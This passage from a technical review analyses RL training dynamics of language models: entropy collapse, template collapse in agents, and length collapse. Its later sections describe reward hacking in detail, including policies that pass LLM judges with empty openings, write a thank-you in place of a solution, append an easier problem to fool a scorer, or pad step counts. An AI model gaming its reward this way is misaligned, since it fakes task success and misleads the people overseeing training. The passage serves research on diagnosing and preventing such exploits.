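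$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is the policy's average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted coefficients. They fitted it to runs on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The training covered mathematics and code, with exact checks and no KL penalty. Over 2,400 gradient steps, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200.

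Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the coefficients were nearly the same across three training algorithms, one of which (PRIME) also trains a step scorer. At zero entropy the formula gives $R = b - a$, which they interpret as a ceiling on the run's performance.

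The exponential form adds little to the fit for a policy whose entropy starts at 0.37 and ends at zero. Over that range, $e^H$ departs from a straight line by less than 5 percent of its total rise, so the fit mostly shows that accuracy went up as entropy went down.

The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on how the model is trained. When Cui and colleagues limited updates on high-covariance tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau, and average accuracy still improved from 45.8 to 52.2 percent on the 32-billion-parameter model. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold a 7-billion-parameter model near its starting entropy. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 percent, against 45.0 percent for a run whose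 entropy had collapsed. Accuracy can therefore rise without a lasting loss of entropy, and the "ceiling" depends on the training recipe as much as on the model.

### Clipping, positive advantages and mastered tokens

The covariance result leaves out clipping, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) add to the analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The upper limit, which stops a well-rewarded token from rising further, lowers entropy, while the lower limit, which stops a badly rewarded token from falling further, raises it.

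Both effects arise because clipping mostly affects rare tokens. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token at probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, and it reaches the lower one only if it falls to 0.72, a logit change of 1.25. A token at 0.01 reaches the lower limit after a change of only 0.23. Clipping therefore restricts how much probability rare tokens can gain at the upper limit and how much they can lose at the lower one. Park and colleagues stress that the signs of both effects depend on a few tokens holding most of the probability. This is true of pretrained language models but need not be true of an arbitrary policy.

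Jin and colleagues varied these limits, along with several other settings, while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems with an exact check. Before training, the model's entropy was 0.37, it answered 20.4 percent of benchmark questions correctly on average, and it solved 68.4 percent at least once in 64 tries.

| Setting | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 tries |
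|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit loosened to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit tightened to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
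| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Compared with the four-update run, every change to the clipping limits moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues predict. Removing both limits raised entropy, so the upper limit has the larger effect at the usual settings. But clipping is not necessary for the decline, because entropy still fell from 0.37 to 0.12 with one update per batch, when clipping never takes effect.

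Final entropy varies sixtyfold across the table, while average accuracy stays within three points. Accuracy comes from the best checkpoint and entropy from the end of training, so the two columns may describe slightly different policies. The number of problems solved at least once varies more than accuracy does, and the lowest counts come from runs with very low entropy.

The training data also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy dropped from 0.118 to between 0.024 and 0.029, depending on how they chose the subset. Average accuracy changed by at most three points.

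The last two rows of the table support their main explanation, that tokens with positive advantage drive the collapse. They argue that likely tokens make up most of any sample, so the update makes these tokens likelier still when their advantage is positive and moves probability to other tokens when it is negative.

This does not hold in general. In the two-token example, nine tenths of the entropy loss comes from the negative advantage on the rare, wrong token. Negative advantages raise entropy only when they fall on common tokens. In practice they often do, because GRPO gives every token in a failed response the same negative advantage, including tokens the model gave high probability. The explanation therefore depends partly on how crudely GRPO assigns credit.

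A narrower explanation attributes entropy collapse only to tokens the model has already mastered. In *UloRL*, a Tencent training method for very long outputs, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) define these as tokens in correct responses to which the policy already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy declined in three Qwen3 models during ordinary training, but rose in all three when Du and colleagues left the mastered tokens out of the update.

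According to the theory, each mastered token contributes little to this. In a two-token context under the ordinary gradient, reinforcing a sampled token with probability 0.99 lowers entropy about 1/86 as much as reinforcing one with probability 0.6 and the same advantage. Mastered tokens could still matter because there are many of them, or because updates on them affect other contexts through shared weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

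### Two tests of the covariance result

Later studies disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy changes in real training. Jin and colleagues measured both the natural-gradient and ordinary versions of the covariance between log-probability and advantage throughout five kinds of run, and found only weak rank correlations with the change in entropy at each step. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 transitions between successive checkpoints. Their predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual changes and a median error of 12.7 percent.

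The studies computed the covariance from different quantities. Yu, Li and Wu used logit changes measured between checkpoints over the full vocabulary, so they tested the first formula in this section, a mathematical approximation that should hold for any small change, whatever caused it. Jin and colleagues used advantages instead, so their test also depends on the assumption that each logit moves in proportion to its advantage (or to advantage times probability).

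That assumption is doubtful for language models. Jin and colleagues point out that the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas they trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients. A large advantage need not produce a proportionally large change in the logit. The time scale probably matters too, because changes from one step to the next are small and noisy, while the change between checkpoints is the sum of many steps. Yu, Li and Wu also left out the one run that failed.

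The close match in size is better evidence than the correct signs, because always guessing "down" would also get most signs right if entropy mostly declines. The match shows that the change in entropy can be calculated accurately from measured changes in the logits, but it does not explain why the logits changed.

Jin and colleagues' own experiments provide some evidence for the advantage-based version. They compared two ways of choosing which tokens to drop from the gradient, with the same small fraction dropped each time. Choosing at random among tokens with positive advantage raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058. Choosing tokens with a high covariance, as in Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method, raised it to 0.209. The covariance with advantage seems to identify influential tokens even where it predicts the next step's entropy poorly.

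### Near-zero entropy with good accuracy

Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms, all with an exact check on the final answer. One algorithm, the GRPO variant GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its models still answered 61.0 and 71.0 percent of MATH500 problems correctly when they always chose the most likely token, compared with 63.8 and 71.8 percent for standard GRPO.

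An exact identity shows how entropy can fall without any useful loss. If a policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the entropy of its whole response $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong}),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right.

Suppose a policy is right half the time, with four equally likely correct solutions and sixteen equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39, or 2.77 nats. If training removes all the wrong answers and keeps the four correct solutions, entropy falls by half, to 1.39, with no loss of useful variety. If training instead removes three of the four correct solutions and leaves the success rate unchanged, entropy falls only to 2.08, although this is the harmful change.

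Part of the entropy decline in real runs is harmless. Yu, Li and Wu compared right and wrong responses to the same questions and found higher token entropy in the wrong ones at all 12 trained endpoints, with a clear difference at 10. Average entropy therefore falls somewhat as a policy gives fewer wrong responses.

To look for lost solutions, they used a language model to group valid correct answers by strategy, and checked the grouping against human labels. Every trained model they could measure had lost some variety of strategy during training. The GTPO models kept the least, 83.7 percent at the smaller size and 85.9 percent at the larger. They also had the lowest chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 tries, at 85.6 and 89.6 percent, down from 92.8 and 94.8 percent before training. Very low entropy thus hurt performance over many attempts but not on a single attempt.

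These results come from one random seed and one model family, and the relation between strategies and repeated attempts depends on five or six trained models at each size. But the pattern agrees with the table from Jin and colleagues, where the runs also differed more over 64 tries than on average. They also found that after GRPO training the model gave higher probability to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two shrank. A reward built from the policy's own confidence would therefore become less informative as entropy falls.

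### Entropy collapse under exact and random rewards

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from runs that used exact checks as rewards. Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and code to avoid reward hacking, and entropy collapsed in every run without a countermeasure. Park and colleagues analyze random rewards, which contain no information about quality. If advantages are independent of the response and symmetric around zero, the reward contributes nothing to the change in entropy. That leaves only the effect of clipping, which tends to lower entropy in language models at standard clipping limits.

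So entropy collapse alone is not evidence of reward hacking. A policy can become nearly deterministic because it has learned the task, because the optimizer favors likely tokens, or because it has settled on an exploit. Entropy falls even faster when the reward is agreement with a majority vote among the policy's own answers, but many other settings also change how fast it falls.

Entropy may rise as an exploit takes hold. In the two-token example, rewarding the rare token increased entropy. By the same formula, a rare exploit with a high score should raise entropy as it spreads, and lower it only after the exploit has become common. Anyone who watches only for falling entropy could miss the exploit's early spread.

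A run can also fail completely under an exact check. In Yu, Li and Wu's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8 percent on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and it stayed near zero. (Their main results list 72.8 percent for the earlier checkpoint, a discrepancy they do not explain, but the failure is nearly total with either figure.)

Responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Since almost every response was then wrong, most updates had no reward differences to learn from. Clip-Cov acts only on a few high-covariance tokens, and most of these updates had none, so it did little to help the run recover. The run fits the definition of optimization failure because the proxy and true rewards fell together. The initial cause of the decline is unknown.

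### Entropy explosion

The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which the next-token distribution keeps spreading until the text becomes incoherent or training becomes unstable. It often results from attempts to prevent collapse. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training objective, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other baselines.

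The narrow range makes sense because the entropy bonus rewards uncertainty in every context, whether or not uncertainty helps. When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the task provides no signal to oppose the bonus. A fixed weight that balances the task signal early in training can therefore become too strong later, as more prompts stop providing one. In one of Jin and colleagues' runs, a weight of 0.002 raised entropy continuously in the later stages.

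Looser clipping carries a similar risk. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept entropy high without much loss of accuracy. But entropy exploded when Du and colleagues used the same limit on long responses generated in segments by successive versions of the policy, possibly because old segments make clipping more frequent, so changing the limit has more effect. Jin and colleagues also found that further updates on the same batch make entropy fall faster under standard clipping and rise faster under the looser limit.

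Training only on negative advantages can also push entropy very high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an entropy of 2.18 this way, compared with 0.04 under ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates. Its average accuracy in mathematics rose only from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 21.4 percent. Penalizing failures makes them less likely, but the policy spreads the freed probability over alternatives that may be no better.

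### Template collapse in agents

Entropy also fails to show some loss of variety in agents that act over several turns. *RAGEN* (2025), an early study of training such agents, described an "echo trap", in which an agent that has earned reward with one pattern of reasoning repeats it until its attempts look alike. As this happens, differences in reward between attempts at the same task shrink, entropy falls, and the size of the gradient spikes.

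The follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), reports a failure that entropy does not show. The researchers trained language-model agents on tasks such as Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), navigation on slippery ice, mathematics and web shopping. The agents' reasoning still varied from one attempt to the next, but it stopped depending on the task they were given. The researchers call this template collapse.

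Let $X$ be everything in the agent's context before it reasons and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. The total variety of reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$, which training logs approximate, measures how varied the reasoning is for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

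Suppose there are 64 equally likely inputs, and the agent has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each, with none shared between inputs. The conditional entropy of the reasoning given the input is ln 4, or 1.39, and the mutual information between input and reasoning is ln 64, or 4.16. If the agent then uses the same four lines of reasoning for every input, the mutual information falls to zero, but the conditional entropy is still 1.39, so tracking entropy alone would not reveal the change.

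For real text nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They take each piece of reasoning and compute its probability under the policy given its own prompt, then given every other prompt in the batch. With $P$ prompts and $G$ samples for each, the estimate per token is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left[\log \pi_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)\right].$$

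The bracket is zero if the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, and it cannot exceed $\ln P$ because the sum inside it includes the reasoning's own prompt. With eight prompts the limit is 2.08. The estimate can therefore detect templates, but it cannot rank policies whose reasoning is already easy to match to its prompt. A simpler version counts how often the true prompt gives the reasoning its highest probability. With 64 prompts, this would happen 1.6 percent of the time by chance.

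Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filtering, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Correlations as small as those for entropy show mainly that it is uninformative, although Wang and colleagues conclude that higher entropy goes with lower task success. The correlation for mutual information is also modest, but the measure is more useful as an early warning, because it fell well before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Checks on output format did not help, because some runs with low mutual information followed the required format almost perfectly.

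In the same study, one training variant on Sokoban kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each. Its success rate was 16.8 percent, compared with 12.9 percent with no selection, yet its mutual-information measure was 0.20 rather than 0.83. Low dependence on the input is therefore a reason to read the agent's reasoning, but it does not prove that the agent has become worse.

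### Weak reward signals and the filtering remedy

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by a weak signal from the reward. An update combines a gradient from the task with a gradient from the regularizers, meaning the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. With advantages equal to reward minus the group mean, the task gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}.$$

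If all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the task gradient almost vanishes. The gradients from the regularizers stay as large as before, and they don't depend on which attempts succeeded. According to this account, many such updates gradually make responses to different prompts more alike, while the entropy bonus keeps responses to the same prompt varied.

To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularizer gradient stayed flat. They then trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1 percent success, and the others reached 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 percent. The mutual-information measure fell in the same order, from 0.95 to 0.73. This is fairly good evidence that reward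 variance affects both success and mutual information.

The role of the regularizers is less certain. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model, whose reasoning depends on the input, so it is unclear why the penalty would erase that dependence. The measurements give the size of the regularizer gradient but not its direction. Standard GRPO also magnifies small reward differences, so a prompt with low reward variance may contribute a large gradient that is mostly noise. This noise could produce templates even without regularizers.

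The remedy is to train only on prompts where the rewards differ. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent. On Sokoban this kept about three prompts in eight. *DAPO* already drops prompts whose responses all receive the same reward, and this filter also drops those whose rewards are nearly equal.

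With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent and on the ice task from 67.0 to 77.9 percent. It added 0.6 points on mathematics and nothing on an arithmetic game, both of which started above 90 percent. Every combination of algorithm and model improved when averaged over tasks, but some individual results got worse, including a 3-point loss on the ice task under GRPO. The advantage also disappeared when Wang and colleagues made the ice so slippery that the outcome depended mostly on luck, because variance then no longer reflected anything the agent could learn.

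Rewards in these tasks came from the environments, so template collapse, like entropy collapse, doesn't require a faulty learned reward. With a learned reward, the filter would need more care. An erratic reward model produces high reward variance on the prompts it judges least accurately. A new exploit also raises the variance when some responses in a group use it and others don't. The filter would keep those prompts and could make the exploit spread faster. Once every response used the exploit, the variance would drop to zero and the filter would discard the prompt.

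## Responses that shrink to a few tokens or run to the length limit

Length collapse is easy to see, unlike template collapse, which can leave an agent's responses looking normal. The cause of length collapse is often harder to identify. In some runs the scorer accepts text that doesn't answer the prompt, while in others the responses degenerate even though every score is accurate.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

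Zhao and colleagues came across their collapsed run during an ordinary experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset built from web text, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with normalized rewards, four responses per question and a KL penalty of 0.01. Response length dropped below 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged.

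They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with the same two-word heading for a reasoning section, with no reasoning under it. For most of the others, it wrote a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90 percent of all these responses correct.

Normal solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop there, not to produce an unusual string. If its full solutions passed half the time, stopping after the opening would earn 0.9 on average, and continuing would earn 0.5. If the starting model stopped at that point once in a million times, always stopping would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence. At a penalty of 0.01 per nat, that would reduce the reward by 0.14, well below the gain of 0.4.

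This judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted empty responses unusually often. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten such responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

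A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On ordinary responses, the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders more closely than the 7-billion-parameter judge, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 versus 0.80. But ordinary responses almost always attempt an answer, so few of them resemble those the policy ended up producing.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. If so, judges should accept fewer empty responses when the question is removed from their prompt. Removing it cut acceptance from 88 percent to zero on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and from 79 to 3 percent on the harder MATH. On NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions), acceptance fell only from 62 to 50 percent, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

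Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the large Qwen judge's average acceptance from 67 to 51 percent but raised the small one's from 13 to 40 percent.

To fix this, the researchers trained a judge on examples of the exploit. They generated 20,000 solutions with GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded responses. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted 0.1 percent of the empty responses on average, and 2.9 percent in the worst case.

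The ordinary data accounts for much of this improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the 160,000 responses alone, already averaged 1.1 percent, though its worst case was 11.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed lists of empty responses, so training a policy against it could still turn up others that fool it. They easily found new phrases that fooled GPT-4o by looking for sentences similar to the known ones.

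### Summed step scores and minimum step scores

Grading each step of a solution gives the policy more detailed feedback, but it also makes the result depend on how the algorithm combines the grades. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their alternative, called PURE, gives a step the minimum of the remaining scores:

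$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w, \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the step with the lowest score. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame.

Consider a response with three sensible planning steps, a wrong calculation and a wrong conclusion.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
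| Plan | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Plan | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, the first two planning steps get positive credit even though the solution fails. If the response had stopped after the plan, all three steps would have had positive credit, with 2.4 for the first. The policy can therefore gain by planning and never calculating. Under the minimum, every step up to the error gets the same negative credit, much as a failed exact check would penalize the whole response.

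To implement this, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score $r_t$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$, normalized over the steps of the response. With $T$ at 0.1, most of the weight falls on the lowest score, so the usual code for summing rewards gives approximately the minimum.

Researchers trained a step scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual solution steps, and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The model's average on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent by step 80. A run that added an exact check on a tenth of the problems also collapsed at step 25.

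With minimum scores, the same model reached 49.3 percent at its best checkpoint, slightly better than the 48.3 percent from exact checks alone. It also matched the accuracy of exact-check training on MATH-500 in about 30 percent as many steps. But at step 270 the rate of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. Every run that used step scores alone eventually failed in this way.

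The most stable combination used minimum scores for all 8,000 problems and added an exact check for about 800 of them. Training was as steady as with exact checks alone, and the benchmark average was 53.3 percent. The higher average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference from step scores alone came mainly from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score was 82.5 percent rather than 60.0. The average over the other four benchmarks differed by only 0.6 points.

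Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits that appeared in these experiments:

- **Planning without solving.** With summed scores, the policy described how one might solve the problem but never put in the numbers.
- **One enormous step.** An unsuitable baseline subtracted the other responses' average score per step once for every step in the response. For two responses with the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The system recognized a new step by a blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put the whole solution in one step.
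- **No steps at all.** The policy wrote a thank-you, a birthday greeting or nothing. This was the most common outcome of long training on step scores alone.

### Why a left-to-right scorer can reward an empty answer

Most step scorers are language models that cannot attend to later text, so a step's score depends only on the prompt and the response up to the end of that step. An opening line therefore gets the same score whether a full solution follows or the response ends there. A scorer trained to find errors may rate a polite phrase or a blank line highly because it contains no mathematical error.

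Taking the minimum increases the incentive to stop early, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of a high score, a one-step response has a 95 percent chance of scoring high on every step, and a ten-step response has about a 60 percent chance. Minimum scoring removes the incentive to add easy steps but doesn't reward finishing, which is probably why it delayed the failure without preventing it.

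In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with two new scorers. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions, but only one was trained on the human step labels. The researchers trained the other to agree with a language model's estimates of how plausible each possible location of the first error was. The language model made these estimates by judging many solutions together.

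The scorer with human labels failed first. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B against it collapsed within 50 steps, but a 1.5-billion-parameter policy lasted several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or extremely short responses, such as a pair of line breaks, which scored about 0.65.

With the unsupervised scorer, neither Qwen2.5-Math policy showed reward hacking in 532 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did at around step 100. Its responses still made sense, but it wrote only one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and stopped. The scorer gave these openings between 0.94 and 0.99.

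To find out why the scorers differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third one by supervised learning on labels produced by the unsupervised scorer. Policies trained against it did not write empty responses, but they still exploited it by putting the full solution into a single step. So which exploit appears seems to depend more on the labels than on how the scorer was trained. It is still unclear why the human labels lead to high scores for empty text.

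As with the judge, ordinary tests did not reveal this difference. When each scorer chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.0 percent with the human-labelled scorer and 60.1 percent with the unsupervised one. Choosing the best of eight is mild optimization, equivalent to at most about 1.2 nats of KL divergence, and empty responses are presumably very rare among eight samples from an untrained policy.

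These experiments also cast doubt on exact checks of 10 percent of the data as a remedy. When Gadetsky and colleagues added these checks to the human-labelled scorer, all three policies still hacked the reward, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so earlier than without them. They used minimum scores and the published PURE code, but their scorer differed from that of Cheng and colleagues, and their runs on step scores alone used twice the learning rate. The delay to step 270 and the stability with partial checks are therefore results for one scorer and training recipe, not general properties of minimum scoring.

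### Scorers that read the whole response

The judge in the first experiment accepted empty text even though it was given the whole response and a reference answer. A generative scorer, which writes out its judgments as text, should detect a missing answer more easily because it can process the whole response before giving a verdict, but it may fail in the same way.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained generative step scorers and used them as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In their first setup, the reward was the scorer's final yes-or-no verdict. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add a different problem it could solve, with its solution. The scorer graded the added problem and gave full marks.

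With scorers that judged each step of a solution, reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition fell almost to zero. A scorer that gave only a final verdict seemed to work until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly.

Rahman and colleagues fixed this with exact format rules. A response earned a reward only if it had one answer section, one marked final answer and nothing after it. Under these rules, the policy trained with the scorer that explained its judgments averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers. The rules block only an exploit that the researchers had already seen, but the policy cannot get around an exact rule by writing persuasive text.

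Two other exploits came from counting steps. One reward combined the share of steps marked correct with the final verdict $y$:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. A solution with two bad steps out of eight has a correct share of 75 percent. Splitting the arithmetic into twelve more trivial steps raises it to 90 percent without fixing either mistake. The policy did this in practice, and the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270.

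The other reward averaged the same judgments differently, dividing each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step earned 1 if it was the only one but 0.1 if it was one of ten. This pushed the policy to put its entire solution into one step, whereas the first reward had pushed it to use more steps.

### When leaving out the reasoning costs nothing

Short answers can also be optimal under an accurate reward. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability $p_{\text{long}}$ after reasoning and $p_{\text{short}}$ without it. If the reward is an exact check of the final answer, reasoning raises the expected reward only when $p_{\text{long}}$ is larger. If the two probabilities are equal, as they might be when the task is to label the tone of a sentence, the expected reward is the same either way, and side effects of the training method determine the length.

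One such side effect comes from the GRPO loss, which in its original form averages over the tokens of each response:

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

A correct response of 50 tokens and one of 500 have the same advantage, but ignoring clipping, each token in the shorter one gets ten times the weight in the update. Short correct responses therefore tend to become more likely faster, even though the reward doesn't favor brevity. A length limit adds to this effect by cutting off some long responses before they reach an answer.

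A policy trained on a single problem has almost no need to reason, because it can memorize the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* studies this case.

In this 2026 study, the researchers trained a separate policy on each of 30 problems (ten easy, ten medium and ten hard), with an exact check as the reward. A problem counted as hard if the starting model failed it in all eight attempts.

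Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many reduced accuracy sharply, in some cases to below the starting model's level. In the example with plotted training curves, reaching a high reward on the hard problem also required a much larger KL divergence.

The rewarded responses suggest why. For one geometry problem, the check accepted a response that contained only the correct number. In a group of eight where only that response is right, its advantage is 2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size. The update then reinforces answering without working through the problem, and no other problem in the training set counteracts this. Skipping the work can succeed on a memorized problem, but it hurts performance on problems that need a calculation.

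### Length bonuses and penalties

Developers sometimes reward brevity on purpose, because long reasoning is expensive. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tests what this does to training. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on mathematics problems, with the reward

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

plus a separate reward for correct formatting. Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is the token limit. The second term gives right answers a bonus for being short. The third applies a length term to wrong answers, with weight $\beta$.

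The starting model scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Weight on wrong answers, $\beta$ | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a nonzero weight $\beta$ on the length penalty for wrong answers collapsed, and the researchers conclude that such penalties are the main cause. The evidence is weak, because one of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed. If four of the five runs were going to collapse regardless of $\beta$, there would be a 40 percent chance that the remaining run was one without the penalty.

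The researchers' analysis assumes that the penalty takes more reward from longer wrong answers. In the formula they give for these runs, however, the third term shrinks as $\ell$ grows, so longer wrong answers lose less. If they ran the formula as printed, the penalty pushed wrong answers to become longer and cannot directly explain why responses became short.

The bonus on right answers is a more likely cause, since all five runs had it. Without the bonus, a group in which every response is right would give no training signal. With it, rewards in the group differ only by length, and GRPO's normalization scales those differences up to unit standard deviation. A problem that the policy solves 95 percent of the time produces an all-correct group of 16 in 44 percent of cases. Each of these groups pushes the policy strongly toward shorter responses and contains no wrong answers to indicate that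 the reasoning has become too short. The researchers describe a similar mechanism for the zero-penalty run that failed.

This also explains why a tiny weight can have a large effect. In a group where every answer is wrong, the standard deviation is proportional to $\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels out of the advantage, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.10.

A brevity bonus can raise a policy's reward even if its accuracy falls. The largest possible reward for a right answer here is 1.3, so a policy with 68.3 percent accuracy and the full bonus would do as well as one with 88.8 percent accuracy and no bonus. The collapsed runs had accuracy of only 59.6 to 66.2 percent, which gives at most 0.77 to 0.86 even with the full bonus. The starting model earned 0.888 from accuracy alone. Setting aside the formatting reward, and assuming that MATH-500 resembles the training problems,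 these policies ended with less reward than they started with. The collapse therefore looks like a failure of optimization rather than successful exploitation of the length bonus.

One remedy gives a bonus for brevity only to correct responses, judges brevity against the average length of recent correct responses, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62 percent while keeping accuracy close to the starting model's.

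### Why responses grow to the limit

Training against preference models more often makes responses too long. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that most of the reward gained this way came from longer answers. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model.

A small bias in the comparisons is enough to cause this. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people choose the one that is 100 tokens longer 60 percent of the time. Under the preference formula, this gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A difference in quality that wins 80 percent of comparisons gives 1.39. If the learned score rises linearly with length, about 340 extra tokens raise it as much as that improvement in quality does, and they are much easier to produce.

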